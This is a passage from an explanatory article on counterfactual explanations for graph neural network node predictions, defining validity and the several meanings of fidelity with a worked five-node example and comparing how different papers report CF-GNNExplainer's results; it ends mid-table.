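# Counterfactual explanations for graph neural networks: how validity, fidelity and sparsity are defined and traded off

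## What is a counterfactual explanation of a node's prediction?

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes as input a graph, which consists of nodes, the edges that join them, and usually some numbers describing each node. A common use is node classification, where the model assigns a class to every node, such as a subject area to each paper in a citation network. As with other neural networks, it is hard to tell why the model chose one class over another. A counterfactual explanation helps explain a single prediction by identifying a small change to the graph, such as removing one edge, that makes the same model put the same node in a different class.

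An explainer is an algorithm that searches for such changes. Researchers compare explainers mainly on validity (how often the explainer finds a change that works), sparsity (how little of the graph it alters) and fidelity, a term that refers to different quantities in different papers. All these scores depend on how the model computes a prediction and what exactly the explainer searches for.

### How the model classifies a node

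Two matrices describe an input graph with n nodes. The adjacency matrix A is n by n, with a 1 in row i and column j if an edge joins nodes i and j, and a 0 otherwise. The feature matrix X has one row per node, listing that node's features. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) uses Cora, a citation network that also appears in later papers on explanation. Its nodes are 2,708 papers, its edges are 5,429 citation links, and each paper has 1,433 features describing the words in it. The task is to sort the papers into seven topics after training on the labels of only 20 papers per topic.

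The model does this by message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that many existing graph networks follow the same two steps, repeated once per layer:

m_v = sum of M(h_v, h_w, e_vw) over the neighbours w of v

new h_v = U(h_v, m_v)

Here h_v is the list of numbers that represents node v, initially its features, and e_vw holds any features of the edge between v and w. The learned function M computes a message from each neighbour, and the learned function U combines the sum of these messages with the current h_v.

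The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling is a simple case. With a single layer, its formula is:

Z = softmax( D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2) X W )

The identity matrix I gives every node an edge to itself, so that its own features contribute to its prediction. D is a diagonal matrix holding each node's degree, which is its number of edges including the self-edge. W contains the learned weights. For a single node v, the input to the softmax is the sum of x_u W / √(d_v d_u) over v and all its neighbours u. The softmax turns this sum into one probability per class, and the model predicts the most probable class.

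Each layer carries information across one edge, so a model with ℓ layers uses only nodes within ℓ hops of the target node, the node whose prediction needs explaining. The nodes and edges in that range form the target's computation subgraph. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) relies on the observation that this subgraph fully determines the prediction, so an explainer can ignore the rest of the graph. How much this helps depends on the graph. *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2022) used three-layer GCNs on synthetic benchmarks. The average computation subgraph had about 19 nodes and 19 edges in Tree-Cycles, which has 871 nodes, but 304 nodes and 1,106 edges in BA-Shapes, which has 700 nodes.

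Edits involving nodes outside the subgraph can still change the prediction. If the explainer may add edges, it can connect the target node to a node that was previously out of range. In the GCN, edges leading out of the subgraph also matter, because the weight 1/√(d_v d_u) depends on the neighbour's degree, which counts those edges. Suppose a neighbour's only edge is the one to v, so that its degree is 2 with the self-edge. Adding an edge from it to any other node raises its degree to 3 and cuts its weight in v's prediction by about 18%. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) takes its candidate deletions from ℓ + 1 hops rather than ℓ, to include edges with an indirect influence. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) searches the whole graph.

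### A five-node example

A very small model is enough to work through the definitions by hand. The target node v has a single feature, equal to 0. It has four neighbours, a, b, c and d, with features 1, 1, 1 and 0, and there are no other edges. The model has one layer. It averages the features of v and its neighbours to get a number s, and then computes

probability of class 1 = sigmoid(10(s − 0.55))

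where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model predicts class 1 when this probability exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when s exceeds 0.55.

The averaging rule comes from *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* by Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), who note that it differs from the GCN only by a minor normalisation constant. Because of this difference, every node in the average gets the same weight, whatever other edges it has, so the border effect disappears.

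On the original graph, s = (0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/5 = 0.6, and the model predicts class 1 with probability 0.622. Deleting the edge to a neighbour removes that neighbour's feature from the sum and reduces the number of nodes in the average.

| Edges deleted | s | Probability of class 1 | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/5 = 0.6 | 0.622 | 1 |
| v–a | 2/4 = 0.5 | 0.378 | 0 |
| v–d | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.881 | 1 |
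| v–a and v–d | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 0.763 | 1 |

Deleting v–a changes the predicted class, which is called a flip. Deleting v–d makes the model more confident in class 1, because d was lowering the average. In the last row, deleting v–d as well as v–a undoes the flip, so adding edits to a successful set can make it fail.

### The closest graph with a different prediction

Counterfactual explanations entered machine learning largely through *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). In its standard example, a loan applicant refused on an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. This tells the applicant which external facts the decision depended on without explaining how the model works internally. Wachter and colleagues borrowed the idea of the "closest possible world" from philosophy, so the explanation should ideally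 change as little as possible. They also stressed that such an explanation requires no knowledge of real causes. If deleting a citation flips a paper's predicted topic, the model relied on that citation, but the paper's actual topic stays the same.

For a graph G and target node v, write f(G, v) for the predicted class. The problem is then to find

G* = the permitted graph G′ that minimises Δ(G, G′), subject to f(G′, v) ≠ f(G, v)

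where Δ is a distance between graphs, in the simplest case the number of edits. De Sanctis and colleagues state the problem in this form for whole-graph predictions, and Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations*, describe the extension to single nodes. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. Nobody retrains it on the edited graph.

In the five-node example, deleting any one of the edges v–a, v–b or v–c flips the prediction, so there are three closest counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues thought that several different counterfactuals would often be more useful than a single closest one. When the model has more than two classes, the formula above accepts any new class, whereas *COMBINEX* (Giorgi, Silvestri and Tolomei, 2025) also lets the user name the class that the edited graph must reach. On Cora, a paper could therefore have six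 different closest counterfactuals, one for each of the other topics.

Lucic and colleagues distinguish the edited graph, which they call the counterfactual example, from the explanation, which they define as the difference between the edited graph and the original. In the five-node case, the counterfactual example is v with its three remaining neighbours b, c and d, and the explanation is the single edge v–a. Not all papers define these terms carefully. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) defines the counterfactual for a node as a subgraph of the original graph. This definition is too narrow for the paper's own comparison, because one of the explainers it tests on nodes can add edges, and a graph with an added edge is not a subgraph of the original.

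With four edges, an explainer can simply try all 15 possible sets of deletions (11 of them flip the prediction). With the 1,106 edges of an average BA-Shapes subgraph there are more than 10^332 sets. Most explainers therefore replace the strict problem with a loss that they can reduce step by step using gradients:

L = L_pred + β L_dist

L_pred pushes the prediction away from its original class, L_dist penalises distance from the original graph, and β sets the balance between them.

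This substitution is not exact, and Prado-Romero and colleagues point out that the version used by Lucic and colleagues allows the unedited graph as a solution. In that version, L_pred is the logarithm of the model's probability for the original class as long as the prediction is unchanged, and 0 once it flips. In the five-node example, with β = 0.5, the value Lucic and colleagues settled on, the unedited graph has a loss of ln 0.622 = −0.474, while the graph without v–a has a loss of 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Minimizing the loss would therefore favor the unedited graph, which explains nothing. For this reason, CF-GNNExplainer and the method of De Sanctis and colleagues use the loss only to generate candidates. They run each candidate through the model and keep the closest one that flips the prediction.

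### Permitted edits

The minimum also depends on which graphs the explainer may consider. There are three basic kinds of edit:

- **Deleting an edge**, which turns a 1 in the adjacency matrix into a 0. CF-GNNExplainer makes only this kind of edit.
- **Adding an edge**, which turns a 0 into a 1. Zhang and colleagues combine additions with deletions.
- **Altering a node feature**, which changes an entry of X. Giorgi and colleagues search over edges and features together, with a separate distance for each. De Sanctis and colleagues allow all three kinds of edit, and their method can either switch features off or adjust their values smoothly.

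Some explainers, mostly ones designed for molecules, can also add or remove whole nodes.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate why the choice matters with a synthetic loan dataset, in which applicants qualify if they have an income above 5 and more than 3 connections. Alice has an income of 6 but only 3 connections, so the model rejects her. Adding one edge would get her over the threshold, but deleting edges can only take her further from it. Whether she has a counterfactual explanation therefore depends on which edits the explainer allows, as well as on the model.

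### Factual explanations

Most early work on explaining graph networks instead looked for a part of the graph that is enough to produce the prediction. Such a subgraph, called a factual explanation, yields the same predicted class as the full graph when the model receives it alone. GNNExplainer, the best-known method of this kind, searches for a small subgraph that has the highest mutual information with the prediction. Because the model is fixed, this is equivalent to finding the subgraph on which the model is least uncertain. The user has to set a size limit in advance, which Lucic and colleagues consider a drawback because a counterfactual search determines the explanation's size automatically.

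Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, distinguish factual from counterfactual explanations by sufficiency and necessity. A set of edges is sufficient if keeping only those edges preserves the prediction, and necessary if removing them flips it. The entire graph is always sufficient, so a factual explanation that only has to be sufficient can include many irrelevant edges. A counterfactual explanation that only has to be necessary can leave out relevant ones. In Tan and colleagues' example, a model classifies a molecule as mutagenic because it contains a nitrobenzene group. A factual method may return the whole group plus some edges from unrelated carbon rings, while a counterfactual method may return just three edges, which are enough to break the group when removed but too few to identify it.

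In the five-node graph, the edge v–a is necessary in the sense that removing it flips the prediction. It is not sufficient, because keeping only v–a gives s = (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 and class 0. The smallest sufficient sets have two edges. For example, keeping v–a and v–b gives s = 2/3 and preserves class 1 with probability 0.763.

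## When does a counterfactual count as valid, and why do papers disagree on how often one is found?

A counterfactual is valid if it flips the model's prediction for the target node. For a single node the score is either 1 or 0. Over a set of target nodes, validity is the share for which the explainer succeeds:

validity = (number of nodes v for which the explainer returns a graph G′ with f(G′, v) ≠ f(G, v)) / (number of nodes tested)

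If the explainer returns nothing for a node, that node stays in the denominator and counts as a failure. In the five-node example, an explainer that deletes edge v–a scores 1, and one that deletes edge v–d scores 0 because v stays in class 1.

The formula compares the model's new prediction with its earlier one, so the node's true label plays no part. Zhang and colleagues call this score a "misclassification rate", but their formula also counts changes from the model's own prediction, so a node adds to the rate even if the edits move it from the wrong class to the right one. Tan and colleagues use the "probability of necessity", the share of explanations whose removal from the graph flips the prediction. They also apply it to factual explainers, whose chosen edges may or may not flip the prediction when deleted. Lucic and colleagues report the share of nodes whose prediction does not change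 and call it fidelity, so validity is one minus their figure. Other authors call validity "correctness".

When the user names a target class t, as Giorgi and colleagues allow, a valid counterfactual must satisfy f(G′, v) = t. If deleting one citation changes a Cora paper's predicted topic from A to B, the deletion is valid under the general definition but not if the user asked for topic C. Reaching a particular class takes at least as many permitted edits as the minimum needed to change the node's class at all, and the two definitions are the same when there are only two classes.

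### Checking the flip on the final graph

Many explainers search for a counterfactual by giving each edge a weight between 0 and 1, because gradient-based search requires values that vary smoothly. These weighted graphs could not occur in the data, so the explainer later rounds each weight to get a real graph. Rounding can change the prediction again, and the explainer has to check afterward that the prediction still differs from the original.

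The five-node model shows how this happens. With edge weights, its average becomes

s = (sum of w_u x_u over the neighbours u) / (1 + sum of w_u)

where the 1 is the weight of v itself, whose feature is 0. Suppose the search lowers the weights of v–a, v–b and v–c to 0.7 and leaves v–d at 1. Then s = 2.1/4.1 = 0.512, which is below the threshold of 0.55, and the prediction flips to class 0. But rounding turns all three weights back into 1. The final graph is the original graph, with s = 0.6 and class 1.

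Rounding can also flip a prediction that the fractional weights left unchanged. With weights of 0.4 for v–a, 1 for v–b and v–c, and 0.9 for v–d, s is 2.4/4.3 = 0.558 and the prediction stays at class 1, but rounding then deletes v–a and flips it. A test on the fractional graph would count the previous example as a success and miss this one.

CF-GNNExplainer (Lucic and colleagues) avoids both errors by rounding at every step and running the original model on the rounded graph. CF² (Tan and colleagues) rounds only after the search ends, so some of its explanations may fail after rounding. The probability of necessity counts those failures.

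The procedure is less clear for COMBINEX, the method of Giorgi and colleagues. They describe building the final counterfactual from rounded edges and features, but their pseudocode tests and stores the unrounded version. This may be a slip in notation, but if the experiments followed the pseudocode, the validity of 1.000 they report on CiteSeer, a citation network, could include counterfactuals that no longer change the model's prediction once rounded.

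### Permitted edits limit validity

Even a perfect search cannot find a counterfactual that does not exist. The highest validity that any explainer can reach is the share of nodes whose flip cost is within the edit budget, the largest number of edits allowed. The remaining failures come from the search:

1 − validity = (share of nodes with no permitted counterfactual) + (share of nodes whose counterfactual the search missed)

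Papers usually report only the total, although the first part depends on the model, the nodes and the permitted edits, and the second depends on how well the explainer works.

When an explainer may only delete edges, the first part can be large. Suppose that v and its four neighbours in the five-node example all have feature 1. Their average stays at 1 whichever edges the explainer deletes, so the flip cost is infinite. Other kinds of edit can still flip the prediction, such as connecting v to five new nodes with feature 0, which lowers the average to 5/10 = 0.5, or changing three of the five features from 1 to 0.

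The same holds for a one-layer GCN. Its score for the predicted class y minus its score for another class c is the sum of

x_u (W_y − W_c) / √(d_v d_u)

over v and its neighbours u, where W_y and W_c are the columns of weights for the two classes. If every node in the sum has features that favour y over c, every term is positive. Deleting edges removes some terms and rescales others, but it cannot make a positive term negative. CF-GNNExplainer also never deletes the self-edge, so v's own term always remains. If this is true for every other class c, no set of deletions can flip the node. The argument does not carry over directly to deeper models, where deleting an edge between two neighbours also changes the representations that those neighbours pass on.

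Zhang and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified model that sums neighbours' contributions without adjusting for degree. They assume every neighbour supports the predicted class but allow v's own features to count against it. If the weakest neighbour alone outweighs v's own contribution, the prediction stays the same as long as one neighbour remains. The flip cost may then be finite but high. For example, if v has feature 0 and its four neighbours have feature 2, one remaining neighbour still gives an average of 1, so a flip takes all four deletions, which an edit budget of three would rule out.

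In the loan example of Zhang and colleagues, Alice's application is rejected. If the model approves only applicants with more than 3 connections, no deletion can flip her decision, but a single deletion would flip the decision for an approved applicant with 4 connections. A method restricted to deletions can therefore explain that approval but not Alice's rejection. An applicant with an income of 4 would need a change in features, because changing edges can't meet the income condition.

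Zhang and colleagues also measured how validity changes when additions become unavailable. They ran their own explainer, ATEX-CF, on Cora with a budget of 20. Each deletion used 1 unit of the budget, and they varied how much each addition used. Validity was 0.70 when an addition also used 1 unit, and fell to 0.42 when it used 21, more than the whole budget. The successful explanations in that last setting used only 1.78 deletions on average, so the budget was probably not the obstacle. Still, 0.42 is not the true limit for deletions, because ATEX-CF does not try every possible set. In the same paper, CF-GNNExplainer reached 0.49 on Cora using deletions alone and a budget of 5.

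Allowing more kinds of edit can only raise the limit on how often a counterfactual can be found, but it also gives the explainer more graphs to search. In the comparison by Villia and colleagues, D4Explainer, a generative method that can add and delete edges, changed the predicted class of 53% of the tested nodes on the synthetic benchmark BA-Shapes. CF-GNNExplainer did so for all the nodes it was tested on by only deleting edges.

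### One explainer, very different results

CF-GNNExplainer is a common baseline, so several papers report its validity on the same datasets. Two of these datasets are synthetic. Tree-Cycles is a binary tree with six-node cycles attached, and the model predicts whether a node belongs to a cycle. BA-Shapes is a random graph with five-node "houses" attached, and the model predicts whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside any house. CiteSeer, Cora and PubMed are citation networks.

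| Dataset | Validity of CF-GNNExplainer |
|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.79 (Lucic and colleagues); 1.00 (Tan and colleagues); 0.49 (Zhang and colleagues); 0.387 (Villia and colleagues) |
| BA-Shapes | 0.61 (Lucic and colleagues); 0.753 (Tan and colleagues); 0.64 (Zhang and colleagues); 1.00 (Villia and colleagues) |
| CiteSeer | 0.695 (Tan and colleagues); 0.108 (Giorgi and colleagues) |
| Cora | 0.49 (Zhang and colleagues); 1.00 (Villia and colleagues) |
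| PubMed | 1.00 (Villia and colleagues) |

No study is consistently more favourable to CF-GNNExplainer. Among these papers, Villia and colleagues report the lowest validity on Tree-Cycles but the highest on BA-Shapes. The papers document several differences in experimental setup, but none isolates their effect on validity, so the causes below are mostly inferred from the reported numbers.

### Which nodes the studies tested

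Lucic and colleagues write that they generated a counterfactual for each node in the graph, but elsewhere they refer to the nodes in the test set. The choice of nodes can greatly affect how often a counterfactual is found. One of their baselines deletes every edge among the target node and its direct neighbours. On Tree-Cycles, it flipped the prediction for 54% of nodes, but for none that the model had placed in a cycle.

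This is probably because the deletions leave the target isolated. Nodes in this benchmark have no informative features, so the model has to put every isolated node in the same class. Nodes already in that class cannot flip this way. In this model the class was apparently "cycle", which would make validity on cycle nodes very different from validity on tree nodes.

Tan and colleagues report using 20% of the nodes as a test set, but their Tree-Cycles results suggest that they tested only the nodes in that set that lie on cycles. A 20% test set would contain about 174 nodes, of which about 72 should lie on cycles. For three of their four explainers, every score matches a whole number divided by 72. For instance, 31.94% is 23/72.

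The results reported by Villia and colleagues also suggest that CF-GNNExplainer and CF² were tested on different nodes, even within one study. Dividing CF-GNNExplainer's total running time by its time per node gives about 31 nodes on Tree-Cycles and 40 on BA-Shapes, although the test sets had 88 and 70 nodes. Its validity of 0.387 on Tree-Cycles matches 12 successes out of 31. On BA-Shapes, 400 of the 700 nodes belong to houses, so a test set of 70 should contain about 40 house nodes, which matches the estimate from the timings. CF²'s validity scores of 0.352 on Tree-Cycles and 0.686 on BA-Shapes instead match 31 successes out of 88 and 48 out of 70, which are the full test sets.

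Testing only house nodes could help explain the perfect score on BA-Shapes. These nodes belong to small structures that a single deletion can break, and the counterfactuals Villia and colleagues found there averaged 1.10 deletions. Node selection cannot explain the different scores on Tree-Cycles, however. Tan and colleagues seem to have tested cycle nodes, as do Villia and colleagues, yet one study reports 1.00 and the other 0.387.

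How often a counterfactual is found also depends on whether the model classified the node correctly. In a separate experiment on Cora with a two-layer GCN, Zhang and colleagues found that CF-GNNExplainer had a counterfactual for 54 of 280 correctly classified nodes (19%) and 76 of 220 misclassified ones (35%). Any mix of these two groups would give a rate between 19% and 35%, so the 0.49 in their main comparison must reflect some other difference between the experiments.

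### The model under explanation

Every study trained its own model, and a counterfactual only has to change that model's prediction. Lucic and colleagues used three-layer GCNs with 20 hidden units per layer and at least 87% test accuracy. Tan and colleagues also used three layers, with 16 hidden units on the synthetic datasets, and reached about 98% accuracy on both. Villia and colleagues do not state the depth or accuracy of the model they explained.

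Something besides CF-GNNExplainer itself probably changed between the first two studies, such as the model or the choice of nodes, because GNNExplainer, the factual method, shows the same increase. Both studies tested GNNExplainer by deleting the six edges it ranked as most important. On Tree-Cycles, this flipped the prediction for 45% of nodes in Lucic and colleagues' experiments and 100% in Tan and colleagues'. On BA-Shapes, the figures were 18% and about 72%.

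The gap on CiteSeer follows this pattern. CF-GNNExplainer scored 0.695 in the study by Tan and colleagues and 0.108 in the study by Giorgi and colleagues, while CF² scored 0.71 and 0.010. Both studies used three-layer GCNs, so depth cannot explain the gap. The first study's model had 32 hidden units per layer and the second's had 128, and the two probably differed in other details of training.

Giorgi and colleagues also tried random changes to edges, which flipped the predictions for 12.3% of nodes, and random changes to features, which flipped 51.4%. This suggests that their model relied much more on the words in each paper than on its citations. If so, an explainer that can only delete edges may have had no counterfactual to find for many nodes.

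The same study may contain an extreme case. Giorgi and colleagues also tested explainers on a Chebyshev network, which combines information from different distances in the graph using a series of polynomials. They set the length of this series to 1. By their formula, this leaves only the first term, which multiplies each node's features by learned weights and uses no edges, so no edge edit could change the model's predictions. This would explain why random edge changes and CF-GNNExplainer both had a validity of exactly 0 on CiteSeer with this network, but not why CF² had a validity of 0.210.

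The model's confidence also matters. Villia and colleagues report that on Cora, where CF-GNNExplainer flipped the prediction for every node, the model's probability for the original class fell by only 0.137 on average. The original class can have a probability of at most 0.5 after a flip, so it averaged at most 0.637 before the edits. Many of these predictions were already uncertain, which may be why they were so easy to flip.

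### Search settings, budgets and repeated attempts

Lucic and colleagues tuned CF-GNNExplainer by choosing the settings that produced the most counterfactuals. They tried learning rates of 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and chose 0.1 with 500 search steps per node. Giorgi and colleagues kept the original settings. Villia and colleagues also used 500 steps, but with a learning rate of 0.01, which Lucic and colleagues had rejected.

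A learning rate ten times smaller could well cause failures. CF-GNNExplainer gives each edge a score that starts at 1, and deletes the edge once the score drops below 0. With plain gradient descent, the score can reach 0 within 500 steps only if the gradient averages at least 0.02 at the original learning rate, or 0.2 at the lower one. An edge with a weaker effect on the loss would never be deleted. Consistent with this, every counterfactual that Villia and colleagues found on Tree-Cycles deleted exactly one edge, while those of Lucic and colleagues deleted 2.09 on average.

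The lower learning rate may not have hurt the results on BA-Shapes, where Lucic and colleagues used a momentum of 0.9. Momentum carries part of each step over into the next, and at 0.9 it can make steady movement up to ten times faster. They used no momentum on Tree-Cycles. Villia and colleagues do not report whether they kept these settings. If they did, the lower learning rate would have slowed the search mainly on Tree-Cycles.

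Zhang and colleagues also limited every explainer to five edits, whereas Lucic and colleagues set no limit. The limit probably lowered validity somewhat, but it cannot account for the whole gap on Tree-Cycles. The counterfactuals that Lucic and colleagues found there averaged 2.09 deletions, and each had at least one, so at most 22% can have had six or more. Removing all of these would lower validity from 0.79 to about 0.62, still well above the 0.49 that Zhang and colleagues report.

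Repeated attempts can make validity much higher, because a node counts as a success if any one attempt changes its predicted class. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 500 attempts would succeed for more than 99% of nodes. CF-GNNExplainer's 500 steps are not independent, but each can produce a new candidate. Lucic et al., Giorgi et al. and Villia et al. all used 500 steps, so the number of steps does not explain why their results differ.

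Lucic and colleagues also gave a random baseline many attempts per node, in which it deleted random sets of edges and kept the smallest set that flipped the prediction. It found a counterfactual for every node on both Tree-Cycles and BA-Shapes, although on BA-Shapes it deleted 503 edges on average. Since deletions alone could flip every node's prediction, CF-GNNExplainer's failures in that study (21% of nodes on Tree-Cycles and 39% on BA-Shapes) came from its search, not from its restriction to deletions.

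The low score that Villia and colleagues report for CF-GNNExplainer on Tree-Cycles is harder to interpret. D4Explainer changed the prediction for every node it was tested on in that dataset, with 1.33 edits on average, but it could also add edges. Perhaps many of the predictions could not be changed by deletions alone, or CF-GNNExplainer missed the deletions that would have worked. A random baseline would have helped to distinguish these possibilities, but Villia and colleagues left it out for node classification because they expected random edits near the target to be likely to change its prediction anyway.

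On Tree-Cycles, it is feasible to test every possible set of edge deletions. With a three-layer model, the average computation subgraph has about 19 edges, which gives 524,288 sets, including the empty set. Running the model on all of them would show whether a typical node has a counterfactual under deletion and, if so, the fewest deletions needed to produce one.

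## What does a fidelity score measure?

A fidelity score is meant to measure whether an explanation is faithful to the model, meaning that it points to things the model really used. Papers measure this with different formulas, and a high score is good for some of them and bad for others. Validity is defined more consistently, since its several names all refer to how often the predicted class changes.

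The table shows the main versions for a single target node and their values when an explainer deletes v–a in the five-node example. p(G) is the model's probability for the class it originally predicted, and p(G′) is its probability for the same class after the edits. G_S is the graph that keeps only the edges in the explanation. The number c is 1 if the original prediction matches the node's true label and 0 otherwise, and c′ is defined the same way for the prediction on the counterfactual graph.

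| Score | Formula | Possible values | Better | Deleting v–a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged-prediction rate | 1 if the prediction stays the same, 0 if it flips | 0 or 1 | lower | 0 |
| Probability-drop fidelity | p(G) − p(G′) | −1 to 1 | higher | 0.245 |
| Fidelity+ | p(G) − p(G′), or 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise | −1 to 1 | higher | 0.245, or 1 |
| Fidelity− | p(G) − p(G_S), or 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise | −1 to 1 | lower | 0.245, or 1 |
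| Label-based fidelity | c − c′ | −1, 0 or 1 | higher | 1 if the true class is 1, −1 if it is 0 |

Papers report averages of these scores over many nodes, or over many graphs when the model classifies whole graphs.

### The share of predictions that stay the same

Lucic and colleagues use "fidelity" for the share of predictions that stay the same, so they want a low score. They take the term from earlier work on explanations, where agreement with the model is usually desirable. On Tree-Grid, a synthetic benchmark made of a binary tree with three-by-three grids attached, CF-GNNExplainer scored 0.07, meaning it changed the prediction for 93% of the nodes.

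Verma, Medya and colleagues (2023) use the same definition in *Empowering Counterfactual Reasoning over Graph Neural Networks through Inductivity*. Their explainer, InduCE, uses reinforcement learning to choose which edges to add or delete, one at a time. They suggest that fidelity may be their most important measure, ahead of the number of edits and the share of edited edges that belong to the right part of the graph. This makes sense because an explainer could do well on the other two by finding counterfactuals for only the easiest nodes.

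This version of fidelity adds nothing to a table that already includes validity, and it is easy to misread. In the experiments of Verma and colleagues, CF² had a fidelity of 98.45% on Tree-Grid, which means that it failed on nearly every node. Under most other definitions of fidelity, the same score would be excellent.

### How far the probability falls

*Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (Bajaj, Chu and colleagues, 2021) measures fidelity as the drop in the model's confidence when the explanation's edges are removed from the graph. Villia and colleagues also report a probability drop. In the five-node example, deleting v–a scores 0.245, while deleting v–d scores −0.258 because it makes the model more confident.

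Unlike validity, this score distinguishes a small change in the model's output from a large one, but it does not show whether the prediction flipped. With two classes, if the probability of the originally predicted class falls from 0.99 to 0.51, the score is 0.48 even though the prediction stays the same. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the prediction but scores only 0.02. An explainer could therefore have a high average score while rarely finding a counterfactual.

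The size of the drop also depends on how confident the model is in general. Suppose the five-node model used sigmoid(20(s − 0.55)) instead of sigmoid(10(s − 0.55)). It would predict the same class on every possible graph, because the threshold is still 0.55. But deleting v–a would now lower its probability for class 1 from 0.731 to 0.269, so the score would rise from 0.245 to 0.462 even though the explanation is the same. This makes it risky to compare probability drops between papers that trained different models.

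Bajaj and colleagues warn that the score may also depend on how many edges the explanation contains, and they compare only explanations that remove the same share of edges. In the five-node graph, deleting v–b as well as v–a increases the drop from 0.245 to 0.520. If explanations could differ in size, an explainer could score higher by deleting more edges.

Researchers can remove an explanation in different ways, even when the model and the edges are fixed. Bajaj and colleagues found that SubgraphX, an explainer that selects an important subgraph, scored much lower in their tests than in its original paper. The original evaluation set the selected nodes' features to zero but left their edges in place, so these nodes could still pass messages. Bajaj and colleagues instead blocked messages along the selected edges.

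This choice can change the scores substantially, as the five-node model shows. If the evaluator sets the feature of a to zero but keeps the edge v–a, the average becomes 2/5 = 0.4 and the probability of class 1 falls to 0.182. The drop is 0.440, compared with 0.245 when the edge is deleted, because a still counts as one of the five nodes in the average. For d, whose feature is already zero, setting the feature to zero changes nothing and gives a score of 0, while deleting the edge gives −0.258.

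### Fidelity+ and Fidelity−

Papers on factual explanations often split fidelity into two scores. Fidelity+ measures how much the prediction changes when the evaluator removes the explanation's edges, so a high score means the edges were necessary. Fidelity− measures how much the prediction changes when the evaluator keeps only those edges, so a low score means they were sufficient. Either score can use the model's probabilities or its predicted classes.

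Removing the edge v–a gives an average of 0.5, and so does keeping only that edge. Fidelity+ and Fidelity− are therefore both 0.245 in their probability versions and both 1 in their class versions. The edge does well on Fidelity+ but badly on Fidelity−.

A common way to combine the pair is the harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 − Fidelity−:

combined score = 2 × Fidelity+ × (1 − Fidelity−) / (Fidelity+ + 1 − Fidelity−)

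When fidelity is computed from predicted classes, the average Fidelity+ is the probability of necessity that Tan and colleagues use. One minus the average Fidelity− is their probability of sufficiency, the share of explanations that preserve the prediction on their own. They combine the two with the same formula.

The harmonic mean is zero if either part is zero, so v–a has a combined score of 0 even though deleting it is one of the smallest counterfactuals. The pair v–a and v–b gets the maximum score of 1, since removing both edges flips the prediction and keeping only them preserves it. An explainer that looks for the fewest edits does not favor the larger set.

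Fidelity− also requires the explanation to be part of the original graph, so it is unclear how to compute it for an edge that the explainer added, such as the extra connection that would get Alice's loan approved. Fidelity+ is easier to extend to added edges, because the evaluator can always compare the predictions before and after the edits.

### Fidelity based on the true label

The last version depends on whether the model was right. In *GRETEL*, a software framework for comparing graph counterfactual explainers, Prado-Romero and Stilo (2022) define fidelity as c − c′ and describe it as measuring how faithful an explanation is to the model, taking the model's correctness into account. They take the formula from an earlier survey of explanation methods by Yuan and colleagues. Giorgi and colleagues say their fidelity definition follows the later survey by Prado-Romero and colleagues, and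 De Sanctis and colleagues also follow that survey's evaluation protocol.

There are five possible cases:

| Original prediction | Prediction after the edits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| correct | the same | 0 |
| correct | any other class | 1 |
| wrong | the same | 0 |
| wrong | the true class | −1 |
| wrong | another wrong class | 0 |

In the five-node example, deleting v–a scores 1 if v's true class is 1 and −1 if it is 0. The model, the graph, the edit and the change in the model's output are the same in both cases. Only the true label differs, and the model does not use that label to make its prediction. The score therefore cannot depend only on how well the explanation describes the model.

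Using the label is reasonable when the aim is to learn about the world. If a chemist wants to know which part of a molecule makes it mutagenic, an explanation of a wrong prediction may not help much. Prado-Romero and Stilo also point out that the model's performance can strongly affect the explanations, so they report its accuracy next to the fidelity scores.

However, the score is nearly the opposite of what someone needs to understand the model's mistakes. If deleting one citation changes a paper's predicted topic from wrong to right, that citation probably caused the error. This explanation could be one of the most useful in the test, but it gets the lowest possible score.

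A score of 0 is also ambiguous, because the explainer may have failed to flip the prediction or may have moved the node from one wrong class to another. A score of −1 is possible only if the explainer succeeded. For a misclassified node, an explainer therefore scores higher if it finds no counterfactual than if it finds one that corrects the mistake (0 rather than −1).

An explainer could raise its average fidelity by leaving misclassified nodes unexplained. Suppose a two-class model classifies about 76% of nodes correctly. An explainer that flips every prediction gets an average of 0.76 − 0.24 = 0.52. If it returned the unedited graph for every misclassified node, its average over all nodes would rise to 0.76.

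Real explainers may have the opposite tendency, because misclassified nodes can be easier to flip. In the Cora experiment by Zhang and colleagues, CF-GNNExplainer flipped 130 nodes, 76 of which had been misclassified. All 130 counterfactuals were valid, but their average label-based fidelity could be at most 54/130 = 0.42, and it would be −0.17 if every misclassified node had moved to its true class.

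### Why the score follows the model's accuracy

The five cases give a simple formula for the average. Among the nodes that flipped, let a be the share that the model originally classified correctly, and let r be the share that moved to their true class. The first group scores 1, the second scores −1, and all other flipped nodes score 0, so

average over flipped nodes = a − r

With two classes, every misclassified node that flips moves to its true class, so r = 1 − a and the average is 2a − 1. If the explainer flips every node, a is the model's accuracy on the tested nodes. Any two explainers that flip every node therefore get the same score, whether they change one edge or replace the entire graph.

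Two papers report both model accuracy and fidelity for two-class tasks, so we can check this. All the results below are for whole-graph classification, and the explainers flipped the model's prediction for at least 99% of the graphs.

| Dataset | Model accuracy | 2 × accuracy − 1 | Reported fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
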